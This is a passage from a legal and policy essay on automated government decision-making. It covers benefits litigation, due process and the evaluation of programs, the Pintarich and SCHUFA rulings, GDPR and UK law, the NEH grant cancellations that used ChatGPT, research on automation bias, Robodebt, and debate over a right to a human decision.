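In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas looked for patterns in 71 federal and state court dockets. Each involved a challenge to an algorithm-based decision about disability, unemployment or food benefits. The failures arose when officials and contractors translated statutes into computer instructions. Some programs used flawed data, as Idaho's did, and some had badly chosen rules, such as treating silence as fraud. Others ran into the limits of sorting people into categories, since a claimant's circumstances may not fit any of them. Gules-Guctas concludes that these are failures of government as well as of technology, and that agencies cannot deal with them just by fixing each fault after somebody complains.

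*Beyond Explanation* describes 30 disputes over government benefits and records how much the challengers learned about the system in each. In the Idaho and Arkansas cases, they got full access to the system and forced a change. In a 2012 Indiana case, they got no access and lost, but in California in 2021, people locked out of unemployment benefits succeeded without access. Access probably helps people win, although people with strong cases may also find it easier to get.

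Lawsuits are a good source for learning how programs go wrong, because they produce expert reports and sworn testimony that agencies would not otherwise publish. They cannot show how often programs go wrong, because nobody knows how many correct decisions the programs in the 71 dockets made, or how many wrong ones went unchallenged. People whom a program overpays by mistake, for example, do not sue. *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023), an earlier study based on interviews and court records, found that claimants often suspected an error because the decision contradicted their past experience, which first-time applicants do not have. Even claimants who suspected an error had to persist without an explanation, through hearings that were little use for questioning a program.

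A collection of lawsuits about software cannot show whether caseworkers would have done better. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, a study of American unemployment insurance, found that automation reduced errors in simple programmes but could increase them in complicated ones. In Missouri, people lost food benefits for missing an interview they could not arrange because the agency had too few staff to answer its telephones. A federal judge found a due process violation there, although no faulty algorithm was involved.

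### Testing as a form of due process

In 2008, Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, proposed "technological due process." Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect versions of the state's rules. The system refused Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because it applied income and savings limits that were not in the law. Citron argued that such software makes rules and decides individual cases at the same time, without the safeguards that apply to either.

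Citron therefore proposed that agencies keep an audit trail showing which facts and rules produced each decision, so that a notice could give real reasons. Hearing officers would learn how computers go wrong, and would have to explain in detail why they relied on a program's result. For rulemaking, agencies would publish their code, test it against sample cases and let outsiders look for mistakes. They would not automate decisions that call for judgment. Citron also wanted courts to change how they apply *Mathews*. Paying an expert to examine a program looks wasteful when a judge compares the bill with one claimant's food stamps, so she wanted judges to count everyone whom the same mistake would affect.

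Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that an agency cannot weigh the risk of error under *Mathews* if it has never measured how often its program is wrong, so an agency that uses an important program without evaluating it probably violates due process. They would have agencies keep evaluating a program after it goes into use, because claimants ask things that laboratory tests do not anticipate. The evaluation would also be stricter for programs with more power, a principle that Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) had defended earlier in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*. A tool that turns scanned forms into text may need only spot checks, while one that rejects claims by itself might need a controlled trial.

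They show that government can do this by describing the Internal Revenue Service's telephone help line. Auditors began testing it with sample tax questions in the 1970s, and their first small survey found that about 87 percent of the answers were right. The service disliked the auditors' methods and built its own testing system, which measured accuracy at 90.4 percent in 2023. In 1989 the service tried a program to guide its staff through callers' questions, and accuracy seemed to improve by 21 percent. But auditors noticed that nobody had checked whether the staff were using the program properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused more money until the service had tested it further.

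An agency also needs something to compare the software with. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that it set aside a random group of cases for people to decide by hand. If Michigan had done this with 200 suspicious files, and its staff had found fraud in 14 while MiDAS found it in all 200, somebody would have had to explain the difference. The comparison may also favour the software. Ho and colleagues note that in 2023 nearly half of all refusals of food assistance were wrong or came without proper notice, mostly under systems run by people. They accept that testing only new software would be unfair to agencies trying to improve, and they would let those agencies measure their existing performance while the software is running.

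### One person's hearing

High average accuracy does not give any one person a hearing. If a program is right in 99 percent of 100,000 decisions, it is wrong about 1,000 people, and the evaluation does not identify them. Powell wrote about the generality of cases, which supports Ho and colleagues' argument. But he also said that the essence of due process is "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it", which is a right of the individual.

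An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose an agency tests home-care software on 10,000 people and finds that it is wrong about 2 percent of them. That would be impressive, but the errors might be distributed like this.

| | People | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a condition that the program miscounts | 150 | 150 | 100% |
| Everyone else | 9,850 | 50 | about 0.5% |
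| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

Arkansas's problem with cerebral palsy was of this kind. A random sample of 100 files would contain only one or two people with the condition, and an evaluator could easily attribute their results to chance. Evaluators therefore have to run separate tests for groups for whom the rules work differently, but they can do so only if somebody has thought of the group beforehand. An individual who complains at a hearing may be the first to point out a group that the tests missed.

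Hearings serve purposes besides accuracy. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticised *Mathews* soon after the decision for concentrating on technique and neglecting the values that due process serves. A woman who loses her care may want an official to listen to her and explain why, even if the decision was correct. Ho and colleagues agree that dignity and trust matter, and suggest that agencies measure whether claimants understand their rights and are satisfied with the service. An agency can learn from a survey that most people feel ignored, but answering the survey does not give them a chance to put their case to an official.

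Evaluation is therefore a very good addition to a hearing but a poor substitute for one. Ho and colleagues mostly present it that way, though their slogan that "evaluation is due process" goes further than their argument. A claimant can say little against a secret formula, and a hearing officer may simply assume that the computer is right. If the agency had been required to hand over its test results, Dobbs could have pointed out that the program was usually wrong about people with cerebral palsy, without having to understand its code. If the agency had no results to hand over, the hearing officer could have set the program's figure aside and used the other evidence to decide how many hours she needed.

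## Whether a person must make the decision

A hearing officer can set aside a program's figure only if the agency still employs hearing officers. *Goldberg* left open whether the decision-maker had to be a person, and courts and legislatures elsewhere have since faced that question. Even a law that requires a person to decide may not protect anyone, because an agency can employ someone who approves whatever the program recommends.

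### A letter that was not a decision

An Australian court required human thought in a case where that requirement hurt a taxpayer. The taxpayer, Pintarich, faced assessments of about A$1.1 million, including some A$300,000 in interest for late payment. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a computer-generated letter. According to *‘It is a bad look’*, an article in a tax journal, the letter appeared to cancel the outstanding interest and settle the dispute for about A$839,000. It had the Deputy Commissioner's name printed at the bottom but no signature. An official had typed some details into a template but had not read the finished letter. Pintarich used the letter to get a bank loan and paid. The office then said it had never agreed to cancel the interest.

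In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two to one. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that Justices Moshinsky and Derrington required two things for a valid decision: a mental process that reaches a conclusion, and an outward act that expresses it. The letter to Pintarich was an outward act, but no official had considered whether to cancel the interest. The office had therefore made no decision and was free to decide against him later.

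Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a document can still be a decision even if the official behind it had something else in mind (Legalwise Seminars, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). He also found it artificial for the office to disown the sentence about interest while treating the payment arrangement in the same letter as binding. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear an appeal because it had too little chance of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

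The majority had reason to be cautious, because Parliament gave officials the power to cancel interest, and a typing error should not give away A$300,000 of public money. But a taxpayer cannot tell whether anyone considered a letter before a computer sent it, and only the tax office can produce the evidence. The tax office did not have to keep a promise printed over an official's name, whereas Air Canada had to compensate a customer for what its chatbot said about a fare, although nobody at the airline had thought about that answer either.

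The ruling could also hurt people who receive an unfavourable automated result, because courts review "decisions" under Australia's main judicial review statute. If a fully automated refusal is not a decision, a judge may have nothing to set aside. *Deliberation and automation*, an article about the case, argues for a more flexible and modern reading of the word. Parliament has solved the problem by statute in some fields. Social security law, for example, treats a computer's decision as the department head's own. However, the tax office treated the majority's view as established law in its formal response to the case, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*.

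### The European restriction

European law starts from the opposite assumption, that a program can make a decision and that people need protection when it does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by statute or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

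The word "solely" lets a company avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm what the program decided. The EU's Court of Justice partly limited this in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would be answerable under Article 22, because the company that calculated the score was not the one that refused the loan.

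In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the program had used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see. Eric Loomis had no such right when a Wisconsin judge sentenced him with the help of a secret risk score.

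The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would state that automated decisions are allowed in the three excepted cases, and that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then rely on the contract exception without showing that it needed a program to make the decision. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before the changes become law.

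Britain has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on this took effect in February 2026. The act keeps a general restriction only for significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health, race or religion. For most other significant decisions, an organisation may let a program decide alone if it tells the person, lets them respond and provides a human review on request. The act counts a decision as automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". This is a better test than "solely", because an employee who approves everything is involved but not meaningfully. The act also moves human involvement from the start of the process to the end, so a person will review the decision only for those who complain.

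### Fourteen hundred grants

American law has no general right to a human decision. Its nearest equivalent comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936), in which businesses at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had limited their charges without considering the evidence. The Supreme Court held that the statute, which required a full hearing, did not allow this, and wrote that "the one who decides must hear." But when the case returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not question an official about how he had reached his decision. American courts normally presume that the official went through the kind of mental process that the Australian court looked for and did not find.

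That presumption soon failed in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). Congress created the endowment in 1965 to support scholarship, museums and other work in the humanities. Outside experts and staff assess each application, a council of 26 citizens advises the chair, and the chair decides. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, the largest mass cancellation in the endowment's history. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more after Judge Colleen McMahon ordered a proper search and allowed the grantees' lawyers to question the officials.

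Endowment staff began by rating grants made since January 2021 for their connection to subjects that President Trump's executive orders opposed, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body within the Executive Office of the President. Neither had worked in government before joining the administration or ever assessed a humanities project. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and made lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

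For grants that the staff had rated as unrelated to these subjects, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a museum of ornamental metalwork, an edition of ancient Roman laws, old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra and a history of how the plastics industry had lobbied city governments. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that the government had labelled as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone.

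The endowment's acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He told Fox by email that the explanations for some projects showed no connection with DEI and that those projects should keep their money, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the endowment. McDonald later testified that he had been the "final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived. McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf" and found that DOGE had made the decisions.

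The government also argued that ChatGPT, if anyone, had sorted the grants by viewpoint. In a passage that SDNY Blog reproduces, McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen the program, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with a yes from ChatGPT and spared the grant. ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", so its classifications were the government's own. This reasoning applies contract law's tool view to constitutional rights. It works better here than it did for the café owner with a thousand mugs, because the tool did roughly what its user wanted.

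McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the Biden administration. It had denied equal protection by sorting projects according to race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. And Congress had not given DOGE authority to cancel the endowment's grants. None of these grounds is procedural due process. The federal government's duty of equal protection comes from the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, but it limits the reasons for treating people differently and does not require notice or a hearing. McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which American courts usually review agencies' actions.

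The case therefore does not establish a right to a human decision. Fox would have lost on the same grounds if he had written all 1,057 explanations himself. A chair who read every file and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons would have had the authority that DOGE lacked, but would still have violated the First Amendment. It mattered who decided only because Congress had given the job to the chair rather than to Fox or Cavanaugh.

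The ruling complicates the expectation that, because nobody intended the result, discrimination law will fail when software acts. ChatGPT wrote a reason beside each grant, for example that a project "focuses on the history and experiences of a Black community". Fox then defended such answers under oath. An official working alone would probably not have left hundreds of written admissions. A program that produced only a score would have left much less evidence.

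McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations but not to pay the grants, because claims for money may belong in another court. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*). The equal protection ruling is one of the questions on appeal, according to Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The scholarly organisations that sued have a separate appeal in the same court over the closing of endowment offices (ACLS, 2026).

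### What reviewers catch

Fox approved whatever ChatGPT flagged because he was looking for grants to cancel. Reviewers who want to get the answer right also accept programs' mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

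The same tendency appears in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates, but when the system was strongly biased towards one group, they followed it in up to 90 percent of cases. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess applications and gave some of them better AI advice than others. Those with better advice made less effort and assessed the applicants less accurately.

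A reviewer who overrules a program is not necessarily doing the job well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied real bail decisions in which judges could depart from a program's recommendation. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the program when they overruled it, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the program, apparently because they made good use of information it did not have.

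Some of people's deference to algorithms may have little to do with machines. In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) did not find that people followed advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People improved the result when they were better than the program at the task to begin with, but usually made it worse when the program was better.

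The table illustrates why with a hypothetical program that makes 10,000 decisions and a reviewer who corrects 40 percent of its mistakes but wrongly overturns 2 percent of its correct decisions.

| | Program wrong in 1% | Program wrong in 5% | Program wrong in 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Mistakes corrected | 40 | 200 | 800 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 198 | 190 | 160 |
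| Wrong after review | 258 | 490 | 1,360 |

The same reviewer makes results worse when the program is excellent, barely changes them when it is fairly good, and improves them greatly when it is so poor that no one should use it. In that last case, 1,360 people still get the wrong decision. An agency can improve these results by having people review only refusals and accusations, where wrongly reversing the program's decision costs the government some money but does not deprive anyone of an income.

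Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks oversight rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people generally cannot do the checking assigned to them, and that the promise of checking makes it easier for agencies to adopt programs the public would otherwise reject. Blame for errors can also fall on the clerk who approved the result instead of the people who bought the program. Green would require an agency to show, before using a program, that it is suitable for the task and that the proposed oversight works.

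### The people in Robodebt

Staff helped run Robodebt, Australia's income-averaging scheme, though it is often described as a machine running without supervision. Much of it ran automatically, and before 2015 officials had checked suspicious cases more carefully, for example by asking employers for pay records. In the scheme's first phase, staff averaged incomes themselves when people did not send in their payslips. Staff also answered telephones and handled complaints throughout, and they could see that many debts looked wrong.

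Several people tried to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. That year Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department accepted his rulings for the people in those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging other people's income until late 2019.

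In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, approved a settlement over Robodebt, finding that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Green's argument fits this history. The government could point to staff, a helpline and a right of appeal, and each made the scheme look more respectable than it was. The radiologists missed errors because they trusted the program, but Taylor and Carney saw the error clearly. Better training in how computers go wrong would not have helped them, because Taylor had no power to stop the averaging and Carney could stop it only for the person in front of him.

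### When review works

The best evidence for human review comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, with help from a program that scores each family's risk. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

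These workers had advantages that Fox and the Robodebt staff lacked. They had spoken to the caller and could look up records, so they had information from outside the program. They were allowed to disagree with it, although they needed a supervisor's approval to go against the highest scores. Screening calls was their whole job, and they had done it before they had the program, so they knew what a serious report sounded like.

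Reviewers also need enough time for each file. Someone who has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, even less than Utah judges typically spend on a warrant. An agency that sets such a quota has decided in advance that its staff will agree with the program most of the time.

Consequences can be the hardest condition to arrange. An official who overrules a program and is wrong has to explain why, while one who follows it can blame the computer. Agencies could make this fairer by asking for reasons in a sample of both kinds of case. They could also copy airport security, which tests its X-ray screeners by adding pictures of weapons to images of real luggage. An agency that added known mistakes to its reviewers' files would learn what share the reviewers catch, which is the evidence Green asks for.

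European regulators already demand some of this. Under their guidance on Article 22, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The bail study suggests that authority alone is not enough, since the judges had it and most used it badly. Having information that the program lacks seems to matter more. There is little reason to expect reviewers to do better than the program when they have only the same information as the program, such as a spreadsheet description of a grant.

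### The case against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, accepts that automated decisions can be unfair but doubts that people should have a right to human ones. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq finds that none of the possible arguments for such a right justifies it in general. Accuracy does not justify it, because a well-designed program is sometimes more accurate than a person. The need for an explanation does not either, because human reasoning is also hard to observe, and the explanation an official gives may not be the real reason for the decision. Nor does people's wish to take part in decisions about themselves, because governments already make many decisions without hearing from anyone, and an agency that uses a program can still invite evidence.

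Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. The state would have to show that it had designed and tested the program properly for the task, including for discrimination. This right would have helped the people in Robodebt more than a human decision did, because averaging would have failed any serious test. It would also have helped Pintarich, since the fault was in a template that nobody had checked.

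*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, defends human judgment on a ground that does not depend on accuracy. It argues that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to be judged. Unlike a program, a juror can imagine being the defendant and may one day be one. This is a strong argument for juries, and for criminal courts generally. It is weaker for a benefits office, where the official who refuses a claim may never have needed benefits, and it hardly seems to apply to a parking fine.

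Others argue that people feel better treated by a human. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that Americans rated a human judge as fairer than an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons that people could follow. It seemed to come mainly from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness rather than concerns about dignity, so the objection may weaken as programs improve.

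In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban instead emphasize that people should be able to challenge an automated decision under procedures set out in law. This avoids much of Huq's criticism, because a program could make every initial decision, and a person would be needed only when someone disputes it. It also fits the evidence on review, since a person who complains usually brings information that the program did not have.

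In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) add that lawmakers should say what the person is there to do. The person may be there to catch errors, slow the process down, explain it, take responsibility or treat someone with respect, and each purpose needs different training and powers. Huq's test covers catching errors well and the other purposes less well.

A human decision-maker can also be a witness to unlawful conduct, a purpose that most of these arguments omit. McDonald failed to save the grants and Taylor failed to stop the false debts, but both put their objections in writing. McDonald's email became central evidence that DOGE had taken over his job, and Taylor later told the royal commission what she had seen. A program tested to Huq's standard would make fewer mistakes, but if an agency used it for something unlawful, there might be nobody inside the agency who had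 noticed and could testify.
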